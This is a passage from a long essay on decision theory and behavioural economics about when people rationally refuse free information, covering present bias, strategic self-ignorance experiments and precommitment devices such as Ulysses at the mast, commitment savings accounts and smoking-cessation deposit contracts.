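Records kept by someone else help with both problems. If a colleague has logged 200 of the agent's past readings and 50 were backwards, the error rate is about a quarter, and such a result would be unlikely if the true rate were below 1/6. The agent only has to count, which is easier than judging its own reasoning and harder to distort. It doesn't need to know the exact rate, only whether it is above or below the threshold. An even simpler record would compare how well the agent's decisions turned out with and without the test. This would reflect every kind of error in the table, as well as kinds nobody had thought of, provided that the agent hadn't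 chosen the easier cases for one method.

The reply has limits. Like the biased leader in the previous section, the agent may accept the record in general but treat the current case as an exception. It can reduce that risk by consulting the record before it knows what the evidence is about, or by letting the colleague decide whether it sees the evidence. Another limit is that Ann uses her friends' mistakes as a guide to her own, which is reasonable for coin tosses but less so for matters where people differ widely.

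Rare disasters are the hardest case. With act C available, the agent should refuse the test if its own chance of jumping to certainty is more than about 1 in 58. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower, it would need a record of roughly 170 similar cases without such an error. Someone facing a grave decision for the first time has no such record of her own and can only rely on the records of people who have faced something similar.

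## Keeping a later self or a rival part uninformed

An agent can have a reason to refuse free evidence even if every part of it updates perfectly. Good's theorem assumes that whoever chooses after the evidence arrives has the utilities the agent has now. This assumption fails for people whose priorities change as a temptation gets closer, and for agents whose parts pursue different ends. One part may then do better, by its own standards, if another part knows less.

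### Present bias

Economists call the most familiar change of this kind present bias. A person with present bias gives extra weight to the present over all later periods. The standard formula, as Harris and Laibson give it in *Instantaneous Gratification*, multiplies utility now by 1, utility one period ahead by βδ, utility two periods ahead by βδ², and so on. The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and is close to 1 over a few days. β represents present bias and, if it is below 1, reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion.

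Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Filling in his tax return on Tuesday would take a man 6 units of effort and save him a 10-unit fine on Wednesday. On Monday, both the effort and the fine lie ahead, so he values the plan at 1/2 × (10 − 6) = 2 and intends to carry it out. On Tuesday, the effort counts for the full 6 but the fine for only 5, so he puts the job off. He has learned nothing new and has not miscalculated. Economists often treat such a person as a series of selves, one for each period, who share the same beliefs but weigh the consequences differently.

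### Good news that does harm

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) showed that when something is pleasant now but may be harmful later, a person like this may choose to stop learning about it before he knows the facts, even if the information is free.

Suppose a restaurant will offer a man a cheese dish on Tuesday. Eating it would give him pleasure worth 3, but with probability θ it would make him ill on Wednesday, a harm of 10. θ depends on how well he tolerates the cheese, and he thinks 0.4 and 1.0 are equally likely. On Monday he can take a free test that reveals θ. His β is 1/2.

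1. If he doesn't take the test, he puts the risk at 0.7 on Tuesday. The expected harm is 7, which counts for 3.5. This is more than 3, so he abstains.
2. If the test shows a risk of 1.0, the harm counts for 5, and he also abstains.
3. If the test shows a risk of 0.4, the expected harm is 4, which counts for only 2, so he eats the dish.
4. On Monday, the pleasure and the illness both lie ahead and get the same weight. He therefore values eating the dish at a risk of 0.4 at 3 − 4 = −1, leaving out the weight they share.

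The test has an even chance of changing the outcome from 0 to −1, so on Monday it is worth −0.5 to him, and he should refuse it. He has to fear good news, because he will eat the dish only if he learns that it is safer than he thought. Savage's point that he can ignore the result doesn't help, because on Tuesday he won't want to ignore it.

The two selves disagree only when the risk is in a middle range.

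| Estimated risk | What the Monday self prefers | What the Tuesday self does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Eat | Eats |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Abstain | Eats |
| Above 0.6 | Abstain | Abstains |

News harms the Monday self when it moves the estimate from above 0.6 into the middle range. If the estimate is already below 0.6, the man will eat the dish without the test, and no result can make things worse, because he will either still eat it or learn of a risk high enough to stop him, which he would want on Monday. So ignorance can work as self-discipline only for someone who abstains while ignorant.

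Learning the risk can benefit even someone who would abstain without the test. Suppose the risk might also be 0.1, and that risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 have probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The average risk is 0.625, so he still abstains without the test. But if the risk is 0.1, both selves would want him to eat the dish, which the Monday self values at 3 − 1 = 2.

| What he learns | If the risk is 0.1 | If the risk is 0.4 | If the risk is 1.0 | Value on Monday |
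|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Abstains (0) | Abstains (0) | Abstains (0) | 0 |
| The exact risk | Eats (+2) | Eats (−1) | Abstains (0) | 0.25 |
| Only whether the risk is 0.1 | Eats (+2) | Abstains (0) | Abstains (0) | 0.5 |

The full test is now worth taking, but a vaguer report would be better still. If he learns only that the risk is not 0.1, he estimates it at 0.8 and abstains. A doctor who wanted to help the Monday self could agree in advance to tell him only whether he tolerates the cheese well.

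The doctor would help less if she read the exact result and passed on only bad news. In the original example, if the man knew that she would warn him only about a risk of 1.0, he would infer from her silence that the risk was 0.4. To keep him abstaining, she would have to stay silent whatever the result, or never look at it.

### Why the tempted self doesn't look

The example so far works only if the man cannot take the test at the table on Tuesday. If he could, he would want to, and his refusal on Monday would achieve nothing. Learning that the risk is 0.4 would let him eat with a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 by his standards at that moment, so the test is worth 0.5 to him.

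Carrillo and Mariotti assume that no self can control what later selves consume or learn. A person may still choose ignorance, because the tempted self also cares about the future. Suppose that after each dinner the man has a 0.9 probability of returning to the restaurant, so he always expects nine more dinners. If he takes the test tonight and it shows a risk of 0.4, he gains 1 tonight, but he will also eat the dish at every later dinner. Tonight he values each of those meals at 1/2 × (3 − 4) = −0.5, or −4.5 for all nine. His net loss is 3.5 if the risk is 0.4, and nothing changes if it is 1.0, so the test is worth −1.75 and tonight's self refuses it too.

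This reasoning works only if he expects to keep refusing. If he thinks he will take the test tomorrow anyway, refusing tonight protects nothing and loses him the 0.5 that the test is worth at this dinner. Both patterns are therefore stable. Economists call each one a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which every self does the best it can given what later selves will do, and bases its choice only on the current estimate of the risk. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that every equilibrium with incomplete learning is better for every self than the one in which the person learns everything. In the example, each self expects 0 if they all refuse the test and −1.75 if they all accept it.

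The arrangement would fail if the man knew which dinner was the last. At that dinner he would take the test, since he would have no later selves to protect. Knowing this at the dinner before, he would have no reason to refuse then either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first dinner. The example also assumes he knows about his present bias, since someone who believes he will be more disciplined tomorrow sees no danger in the test.

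### Confidence as a source of effort

In a 2002 article, Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to self-confidence. A person with present bias gives up too easily on tasks whose rewards come later, and a high opinion of her own ability can make up for this. She may therefore have a reason not to find out how able she is.

The numbers from the restaurant also fit a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying has a disutility of 3 now and gives her a chance θ of passing, which is worth 10 to her later. She thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.0, and her β is 1/2. Without more information, she puts her chance at 0.7, so studying is worth 3.5 to her when the time comes, and she studies. If a practice test showed that her chance was 0.4, studying would be worth only 2, and she would give up. Beforehand, she would have wanted to study even then, for an expected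 gain of 4 − 3 = 1. The test has an even chance of losing her that gain, so it is worth −0.5 to her. If θ might also be 0.1, the test could save her from wasted effort, so it might be worth taking.

Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who receive bad news and then try to forget it, which works less well than never receiving it. A woman who knows that she tends to forget her failures can't take much comfort from remembering none, for the same reason that the doctor's silence would have been informative. Positive thinking can therefore be self-defeating, but people may pursue it anyway.

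None of this requires mistakes in reasoning. *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (2001), by Bénabou and Tirole, quotes the economist Richard Thaler, who predicted that the ideally rational person of economic theory would "begin losing IQ" as theories became more realistic, but warned against simply making that person dumber. Trimmer and colleagues class both Carrillo and Mariotti's model and the one on self-confidence as models in which people always update by Bayes' rule. People in these models avoid facts because they correctly predict how they would act on them.

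### Parts that exist at the same time

Successive selves are parts of a person only in a loose sense. Some researchers apply similar models to systems that operate at the same time in one brain.

In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (2008), Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo model a forward-looking system that supervises a short-sighted one. Only the short-sighted system knows how much the person would enjoy consuming something today. The supervisor can't rely on a report from the short-sighted system, which would always report that the enjoyment was great.

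Suppose an evening out reduces a man's later savings by 4 and gives him pleasure worth 6 on half of all days and 2 on the other half. By the supervisor's standards, he should go out only on the days when it is worth 6, for an average gain of 1 per day. But the short-sighted system makes him go out every day, for an average gain of 0, and a ban also yields 0.

Brocas and Carrillo show that the best rule requires a person who wants to consume more today to work more today as well. Suppose the man has to do an hour of overtime before going out, where the effort counts as −3 and the pay is worth 2 later. He will then go out only on the days when the pleasure is worth 6. Each of those days yields 6 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 1, for an average of 0.5 across all days. The supervisor gets back half of what it loses by not knowing how much he would enjoy himself. In the restaurant, by contrast, the planning self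 gained from ignorance because the tempted self lacked the information.

The psychologists Robert Kurzban and Athena Aktipis give a different reason for keeping a part uninformed. In *Modularity and the Social Mind* (2007), they argue that the mind consists of many specialised systems, or modules, with limited access to each other's information. Some modules manage what other people think of one's character, abilities and prospects. They have to present a favourable picture that others will believe, and the most effective picture may not be accurate.

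A job applicant who has quarrelled with most of her former colleagues can describe herself as easy to work with, and mean it, if the part of her that answers the interviewer's questions has no access to the details. She doesn't have to remember a lie or hide her discomfort. Ignorance helps this part because other people are watching, so it can help even if the part has no present bias and nothing tempts it. But an interviewer who has spoken to her old manager will not believe her, and the part that answers would then do better knowing what the manager knows.

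It is much harder to show that natural selection separated these parts for this purpose. Information might fail to spread through a brain only because sharing it takes time and energy. Even if the separation helped our ancestors impress each other, the applicant may not endorse it. If she wants to know what she is like to work with, a module that hides this from her is closer to hostile hardware than to useful deliberate ignorance.

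### Is the agent irrational when a part can't respond?

Philosophers and psychologists call a mental system informationally encapsulated if it can use only the information stored inside it. A person who knows that water bends light will still see a straight stick in a glass of water as bent, and may for a moment believe that it is, because her visual system cannot use what she knows about optics. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes her belief irrational.

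Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, considers two opposed views, which she calls Lenience and Austerity, on whether beliefs have to respond to reasons that encapsulation puts out of their reach. According to Lenience, they don't, because people don't choose how their minds are built and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. According to Austerity, encapsulation is no excuse, because the structure of a person's mind belongs to her and does not coerce her from outside.

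Jenkin argues against Lenience with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He kept these beliefs apart and never noticed that they could not all be true. Most people would call this irrational, even though a barrier between parts of his memory explains it.

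Against Austerity, Jenkin describes two employees who both get excellent reviews. One believes she is doing well but can't stop feeling like a fraud, while the other feels confident but keeps believing she is about to lose her job. The mistaken belief seems more irrational than the mistaken feeling, which Jenkin explains by arguing that emotions are more encapsulated than ordinary beliefs. She concludes that a failure to respond to reasons is less irrational the more encapsulated the system that produced it. Almost no system is completely encapsulated, so nearly every such failure is irrational to some degree. Even vision can take in knowledge over time, as when a chess player learns to see at a glance which moves are available.

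Jenkin's argument depends on intuitions about examples, and she accepts that these might not track what rationality requires. Her view also has an awkward consequence for barriers that people build on purpose. If a man trains himself never to connect his hangovers with his drinking, his belief that he drinks moderately becomes less irrational as the barrier gets stronger. But Jenkin separates the rationality of a belief from that of the person who holds it, who may also have to monitor how they form beliefs. She could therefore excuse the man's belief and still criticise him for building the barrier.

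The man who refuses the cheese test is in a different position, because Jenkin's requirement covers only reasons that a person already possesses and no part of him has the result. When he abstains at an estimated risk of 0.7, he is responding to all the evidence he has. A critic could fault only his decision not to take the test, which was right by his standards on Monday.

### When the tempted part avoids the facts

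In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, ignorance helps a person abstain. It can also help him indulge, and most of the experimental evidence concerns people who seem to use it for that purpose.

*Strategic Self-Ignorance* (Thunström, Nordström and colleagues, 2013) explains this with guilt. A person feels guilty when he consumes more of something harmful than he thinks he should, and less guilty if he doesn't know it is harmful. Suppose the risk from the cheese dish is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and the man would feel guilt worth 1 if he ate it knowing the risk was 0.5.

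If he takes the test at dinner and it shows a risk of 0.1, he eats the dish and gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it shows 0.5, eating would be worth 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5, so he abstains. Taking the test therefore gains him 1.25 on average. If he doesn't take it, he puts the risk at 0.3, eats the dish without guilt and gains 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so at dinner he prefers not to know. By the standards he had the day before, this is a mistake, because taking the test would have been worth 1 to him then, while eating in ignorance would have been worth 3 − 3 = 0.

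He will refuse the test only if not knowing reduces his guilt by more than the odds justify. If he felt half the guilt when there was an even chance that the risk was 0.5, eating in ignorance would be worth only 1.0 to him, and he would take the test.

People who avoid facts as self-discipline should consume less than they would if informed, and people who avoid them as an excuse should consume more. Thunström and colleagues tested for the excuse motive at a lunch in Stockholm. They offered 148 adults a choice between chicken with bulgur and roast beef with noodles, and told them that one meal contained 900 calories and the other 490, without saying which. After choosing a meal, 55 learned which had more calories. The other 93 could pick up a sheet with the answer or a blank one, and 58 per cent took the blank sheet. Everyone who knew the answer could then switch meals.

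The researchers focused on people whose first choice was the 900-calorie chicken meal. Those who took the blank sheet ate 798 calories on average, while those in the group in which everyone was informed ate 558. Some of this gap may exist because hungrier people avoided the information. A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the option of ignorance, whether or not they took it. They averaged 676 calories, still clearly more than the 558 for those without the option.

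The evidence that present bias caused this avoidance is weaker. Thunström and colleagues estimated each person's β by asking them to choose between 5,000 kronor today and a larger sum in two months, and then between 5,000 in one month and a larger sum in three. The average β was almost exactly 1, so the group as a whole had no present bias. A lower β went with more avoidance only after the researchers removed five outlying values. With those included, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction. The money was hypothetical, though, and people may be less patient when choosing lunch.

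Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, ran a similar experiment with 201 adults in Copenhagen. This time the beef was the heavier meal, at 890 calories against 500 for the chicken, and the researchers added a group that got no chance to learn which was which. Of the people who had the choice, 46 per cent avoided the information. Among those who initially preferred the beef, the averages were:

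| Information about the meals | Average calories eaten |
|---|---|
| Given to everyone | 458 |
| Available to those who wanted it | 585 |
| Not available | 608 |

Telling people which meal had more calories reduced what they ate by 150 calories. Offering to tell them reduced it by only 23, which could easily be chance. Nordström and colleagues suggest that people avoiding the information may explain why calorie counts on restaurant menus have had little effect, although diners may also not read them.

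In Copenhagen, neither a questionnaire on self-control nor a measure of time preference reliably explained who avoided the information. Nordström and colleagues think that people avoided it to stay optimistic. Those who had chosen ignorance later guessed that their meal contained 550 calories on average, while those who had no choice guessed 650. This fits a theory in which people choose comfortable beliefs, but a simpler possible explanation is that people who were already confident that their meal was light saw little point in checking. The researchers reply that checking took no extra effort, since both options involved opening an envelope. However, even slight curiosity about the other envelope could sway someone who expects no surprise.

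There was also a faint sign of self-discipline among people who preferred the chicken, the lighter meal. Those who avoided the information ate 315 calories on average, compared with 390 for those who sought it and 345 for those who received it automatically. Perhaps some who avoided it suspected that learning they had chosen the lighter meal would encourage them to finish it. But the two groups that had a choice each had fewer than 20 people, so the difference may well mean nothing.

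### How common is each motive?

Many more studies have examined people who avoid learning how their choices affect others. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses between two options that each pay her and a stranger. She knows which option pays her more but not whether it hurts the stranger, and she can find out for free. Thunström and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Dana and others in which 74 per cent of participants chose the fairer split when they knew the stranger's payments. When participants had to ask to see those payments, only 47 per cent both asked and chose the fairer split.

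*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent avoided information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they received it automatically. If the people who looked behaved as they would have done anyway, the whole drop came from the 40 per cent who didn't look, and roughly two in five of them (15.6 divided by 40) acted more selfishly because they didn't know. The rest may have been indifferent, or would have chosen the same way had they known. According to the meta-analysis, the results are consistent with people looking for excuses so that they can keep a good opinion of themselves.

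People also avoid facts that concern only themselves. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* describes a meta-analysis of 92 studies with 564,497 participants in 25 countries. About a third did not want to know whether they had a serious illness. The figure doesn't show why, and Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, calls deliberate choice only "one possibility". Excuses probably matter less here than in the experiments with strangers, since someone who declines a test for a serious illness usually has no forbidden pleasure to excuse.

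Fear is a more obvious motive. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (2026), a review, proposes that people avoid information to manage their emotions, and that they sometimes seek out distressing facts they can't use for the same reason, because uncertainty is also painful. Trimmer and colleagues describe a model by Golman and Loewenstein that predicts when people will do each. In the model, an unpleasant belief hurts more when a person pays more attention to it, and new information attracts attention. A man who seldom thinks about HIV may therefore refuse a test that would force him to think about it. After a scare, he may take the test because he is already thinking about HIV constantly and refusing would spare him little.

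Neither meta-analysis estimates how often people stay ignorant to discipline themselves, and the calorie experiments were poorly suited to measuring this. Ignorance works as self-discipline only for someone who abstains while uninformed and would give in after good news. Everyone in these experiments got a lunch, and the experiments mainly studied people who had already chosen the heavier one.

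## Precommitment: binding the act instead of hiding the evidence

The man who refuses to test his tolerance for cheese could use precommitment instead of deliberate ignorance. He could take the test on Monday and tell the restaurant not to serve him the dish on Tuesday unless the risk is as low as 0.1, a level at which both of his selves want him to eat it. He would do as well as he did with the doctor who told him only whether the risk was 0.1, and he would also know the exact figure.

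### The wax and the ropes

*The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a passage from Homer's *Odyssey* that includes examples of both hiding the evidence and binding the act. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song, the crew should tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to free him, they should add more rope. Ulysses has to be tied up because he will hear the song, while the sailors can keep the use of their hands.

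In Homer, Ulysses plugs his sailors' ears with wax and has himself tied to the mast. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (1992), in *Picoeconomics*, puts the wax in Ulysses' own ears, which would have made the ropes unnecessary. He treats it as the model for every device that controls attention, such as a gambler's cancelling his subscription to a betting sheet. Schelling remarks that the sailors could just as well have plugged their own ears.

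A sailor who stops his own ears with wax is practising deliberate ignorance, but one whose captain does it for him may simply be under orders. The political theorist Jon Elster raises this point against his own earlier work in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A historian, Jens Arup Seip, had told him that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and he notes that even Ulysses, the standard example of self-binding, also stopped his rowers' ears. In a passage reprinted in *My Most Regretted Statements* (Elster, 2017), he withdraws his 1979 claim that voters use fixed terms of office to protect themselves from their own impulses, and says that no electorate ever did this.

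The wax in the crew's ears also helps the ropes work. If the crew could hear the song, they would want to steer towards it too, and nobody would keep Ulysses tied up.

However, Ulysses gains only the pleasure of the song by listening. If he noticed a rock that the rowers had missed, the ropes would keep him from the helm and the rowers would not hear him shout. Binding itself to a single act protects an agent from being led astray by information, but also stops it from using that information to act better. To use what it learns, the agent has to bind itself to a policy that lets its act vary with the evidence.

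### What each measure is worth

The earlier free-test example illustrates this numerically. Act A wins or loses 10 depending on H, act B yields 0, and ε is again the probability that the agent reads the test backwards.

| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Refuses the test and picks A | 4 |
| Takes the test and chooses freely | 5 − 6ε |
| Binds itself to A, then takes the test | 4 |
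| Binds itself to "A if positive, B if negative", with an enforcer who always reads the test correctly | 5 |
| Binds itself to the same policy, with an enforcer who reads the test backwards with probability δ | 5 − 6δ |
| Binds itself to the same policy, with an accurate enforcer from whom it escapes in a fraction q of the cases where it errs | 5 − 6εq |

An agent that binds itself to A, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, gets the same result as if it had never looked. The enforced policy does better than ignorance and, unless ε is zero, better than free choice.

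Precommitment's advantage over free choice depends on the enforcer reading the evidence better than the agent does. Suppose someone who drives to a party leaves his car keys with a friend, who is to return them only if he is sober. This works if the friend has a breathalyser. If the friend just asks him whether he is sober, the friend's error rate δ equals his own error rate ε, and he might as well have kept the keys. A policy corrects mistakes that the agent makes after the evidence has been read properly, but it can't correct a misreading when the agent and the enforcer rely on the same reader.

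Even a fairly weak enforcer can be useful. If ε is 1/4, free choice is worth only 3.5, which is less than ignorance is worth. But the enforced policy beats ignorance as long as the enforcer stops more than a third of the agent's errors. The advantage over ignorance is at most 1, though, and someone has to write the policy down and find a person to enforce it. If that effort reduces the payoff by more than 1, the agent should refuse the test.

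Policies also fail in situations they do not cover. Suppose that in one case out of 20, an unforeseen event makes A lose 50 whether or not H is true, and that everyone can see this when it happens. The enforcer follows the policy exactly, so it still makes the agent do A after every positive result. This lowers the value of the policy to 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.62 × 50 = 3.2. An agent that refused the test but kept its freedom to choose would switch to B when it saw the event, and would average 0.95 × 4 = 3.8.

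So ignorance has an advantage over binding that the story of Ulysses doesn't show. An agent that hides one piece of evidence from itself can still respond to all the rest, whereas a binding policy fixes the agent's response to everything, including events the policy's author didn't foresee. An emergency clause would raise the policy's value to 4.75, but only if the enforcer, not the agent, decides what counts as an emergency.

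### What a binding device needs

In an early definition quoted by the consultancy The Decision Lab, Elster describes binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make another more probable later. Stopping one's own ears would also count under this definition. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* gives a narrower account, based on the later choice itself. It describes precommitment devices as ways to change either the situation in which a person will choose, as ropes do, or the person's incentives, as fines do.

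Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, explains why someone would want to restrict their own later choices. A traveller who expects to enjoy a film tonight normally asks for a hotel room with a television, because he treats his later preferences as the ones that count. Another traveller knows he will want to watch the film and asks for a room without a television to stop himself. He would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

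*Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists ways to control one's own later behaviour. A person can hand over his car keys, order lunch in advance, shop for food straight after breakfast, or have somebody leave him for eight hours at a cheap motel with no telephone. The tactics that bind him, rather than making temptation less likely, share a few requirements.

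The first is an unambiguous trigger. Schelling recommends bright lines, and limits of kind over limits of quantity. "No cigarettes" is easier to apply than "fewer cigarettes", because a smoker who has promised to cut down can always claim that the next cigarette is within the limit. In one of his examples, a smoker must pay $100 for any cigarette he has not announced 24 hours ahead. The smoker can still change his mind about smoking, since the rule excludes only decisions he makes while craving a cigarette.

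The second is an enforcer whom the changed self cannot overrule, which is hard to arrange by law. Schelling points out that an American could not legally authorise a weight-loss clinic to hold him once he asked to leave. He could agree that the clinic would earn no fee unless it kept him, but he could not sue it for letting him go. A legal promise has to be made to somebody else, and the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Someone who makes a promise to himself can therefore release himself. People get round this by finding another party with its own interest in holding them to the commitment. For example, a man who wants to escape his old habits can enlist in the army, which will enforce his contract.

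An enforcer must also decide whose instructions to follow. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew can rely on Circe's advice, which specified beforehand what to do when he pleads. In other cases, the fact that an instruction came first is little reason to follow it. As a boy, Schelling wanted to toughen himself for polar exploration and went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke cold in the night, cursed the boy who had removed the blanket, and resolved to put it back the next evening. But the next evening he was warm when he made the decision, and he left the blanket off again.

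Schelling discusses a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down, ignoring his begging, while a blacksmith sears the stump of his leg to save his life. Schelling first thought the sailors were clearly right, because he would have thanked them afterwards. He then noticed that he was making this judgment without facing the pain himself. He tentatively concluded that he had no way to tell whether the life was worth the pain, and that he was just siding with the Ahab who wanted to live.

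A device that works by penalties also needs a stake that the changed self still cares about. (Ropes need no such stake, since they hold Ulysses whatever he comes to want.) The man from the previous section puts off his tax return on Tuesday because the effort counts for 6 and Wednesday's fine of 10 counts for only 5. He could leave money with a friend, who will give it away on Wednesday if he has not filed and return it all if he has. On Tuesday he also counts the loss of this money at half, so he must leave more than 2 units to make himself file.

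### Money in escrow against dangerous thoughts

Precommitment devices can be an alternative to avoiding information, though people rarely think of them that way. *Some Thoughts Are Too Dangerous for Brains to Think* (2010), by the pseudonymous WrongBot, describes a decision not to seek out research on sex differences in intelligence. WrongBot had seen intelligent people accept claims about average differences between groups and then start discriminating against individuals, and feared doing the same.

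One reader suggested how this could happen. Someone who correctly believes that people with orange eyes score a point below average may look for signs of stupidity in every orange-eyed person he meets, and end up underestimating them by far more than a point. Over-reacting in this way can justify ignorance even if the evidence is true. Other readers objected that WrongBot's observations were anecdotes, and that nobody can help a disadvantaged group without knowing how it is disadvantaged. Another argued that a person who would stay ignorant to protect a value must hold it firmly enough not to need the protection. That seems too optimistic, since Ulysses was firmly committed to getting home and still needed to be tied to the mast.

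Someone with this worry could read the research and bind his conduct in advance. He might put money in escrow with a friend who shares his present values, and tell the friend to donate it to a charity for equal treatment if he abandons those values. Money is a good stake because it can serve almost any values he might come to hold, so reading about intelligence is unlikely to make him indifferent to it. The friend is a reasonable enforcer as long as the friend doesn't read the same research and change in the same way.

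The trigger is the weak point because discrimination often consists of small judgments that nobody else sees, and the man would have a financial reason to hide them. The friend also has to distinguish a corruption of the man's values from a sincere discovery about what they require, and an arrangement that punished both would stop the man from learning anything about morality. He would do better to bind a particular act. If he is about to assess job applicants, he can fix the weight of each criterion beforehand and let a colleague check his arithmetic, as the city did with its road contract. This covers much less of his life than the escrow does, but the colleague can observe its trigger.

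### Ignorance as a defence against threats

In the cases so far, the agent binds itself to guard against its own later choices. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, distinguishes this from strategic precommitment, which people use to affect others. Schelling calls it a paradox that a person can gain influence over what others choose by giving up some of his own choices. A promise is useful only if others believe that the person who made it has to keep it.

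Ignorance can serve the same purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling observed that a threat cannot coerce someone who cannot receive it. A kidnapper has no reason to take a child for ransom if he knows the father is at sea without a radio. Schelling later gave the related example of spies, who cannot reveal under interrogation names they do not know.

These defences deter the other side only if it knows about them. A kidnapper who thinks the father is at home will take the child anyway, and the father's absence then makes matters worse, because he can neither pay nor call the police. An interrogator cannot easily tell a spy who does not know the names from one who will not give them, and may torture both. If the interrogator does not believe that the spy is ignorant, the ignorance still protects the spy's colleagues but not the spy.

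A different defence leaves the victim fully informed. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagines a robber who orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold and threatens to start shooting his children if he refuses. The police are on their way but will arrive too late. Opening the safe will not protect the family, because the robber may kill them all to stop them helping the police catch him. The man takes a drug that makes him extremely irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. The robber can no longer get the gold by threats or torture, so his best option is to leave before the police arrive.

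The drug protects the man by removing the link between what he cares about and what he does. He still hears every threat, so he isn't relying on ignorance, and nothing physically restrains him. Threats and penalties work only on someone who still responds to the stake, so the drug defeats the robber just as a change of values would defeat the escrow. The remedy is dangerous because the man cannot use his judgment if the robber behaves unexpectedly, and a robber who fails to notice the drug may carry out the threat. Milder versions are common. Elster notes that people sometimes precommit themselves to anger to get their way, since an angry person may refuse a deal that a calm one would accept.

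Refusing to take in threats can protect a person from blackmail, and people seem to do something like this when they dismiss a threatening message without thinking about it. But a person can rarely block threats without also blocking useful information. Suppose a man receives 100 letters. One contains a threat that would make him pay 300, and the other 99 are worth 5 each to him. If he stops opening his post and blackmailers know it, he saves 300 but loses 495. If he instead makes it impossible for himself to pay, and blackmailers know that, he saves the 300 and can keep reading his letters.

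The objection that ignorance throws away useful knowledge is therefore right when the man can bind himself credibly. An agent that reliably follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand would not need the binding. For someone who can do neither, whether to choose ignorance depends on how much useful information arrives through the same channel as the threats. If his letterbox brings only threats, he loses nothing useful by sealing it.

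### Evidence that binding works

Precommitment does not require sophisticated reasoning. In a 1974 experiment by Ainslie, pigeons chose between a small amount of food at once and a larger amount a few seconds later, and almost always took the small one. Ainslie then let them make the small reward unavailable by pecking several seconds before the choice. Some birds came to do this regularly. They did not peck when it had no effect or when they could do so only just before the choice, which suggests that they were not pecking for the sake of pecking.

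Ainslie reports that contracts backed by fines reduced people's smoking, but only while the contracts were in force. This is what one would expect if a penalty changes incentives but not the craving.

Later field experiments offered commitment at random, so that researchers could compare people who had the chance to bind themselves with similar people who did not. In the best known, *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its current and former clients an account from which they could not withdraw until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. Of these, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, even though most people in the first group had turned it down. Women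 whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to accept, as the theory predicts.

A savings account binds its owner by keeping money out of reach. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, tested a penalty instead, also in the Philippines. Smokers could deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine, so the result did not depend on their word. Those who passed got the money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 per cent of those offered the contract signed it, but the whole group that received the offer was 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test. If the offer had no effect on people who declined it, it led about 3 in every 11 of those who signed to quit smoking. The difference was still there in surprise tests at 12 months, so the effect of this contract, unlike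 that of the ones Ainslie describes, outlasted the penalty.

Few people want to risk their own money, and in a larger American trial this made deposits less effective overall than plain rewards. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, assigned 2,538 smokers to usual care or to one of several incentive schemes. Some schemes paid about $800 for quitting. Others required a $150 deposit, which smokers got back with a further $650 if they quit. Ninety per cent of those offered the plain reward accepted it, compared with 14 per cent of those offered the deposit. After six months, 15.7 per cent of everyone offered rewards had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2 per cent of everyone offered deposits and 6 per cent of those in usual care. Yet the researchers estimated that, among people who would have accepted either scheme,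 the quit rate was about 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

A binding device can also leave a person worse off than no device. Suppose the man with the tax return expects that on Tuesday he will weigh the next day's losses at 60 per cent of their value, when he will really weigh them at 50. He leaves a deposit of 1 unit with his friend and expects this to be enough, because the fine of 10 and the deposit would together count for 0.6 × 11 = 6.6, more than the effort of 6. On Tuesday they count for only 5.5, so he puts the job off and loses 11. Without the deposit, he would have lost 10.

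Anett John found a pattern like this in *When Commitment Fails* (2020). She offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings plan with regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. People whose answers suggested they had present bias and fully understood it were less likely to sign up, and those who did were less likely to default. John suggests the people who only partly understood their bias chose penalties too small to overcome it.

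## Learning everything while acting on the prior

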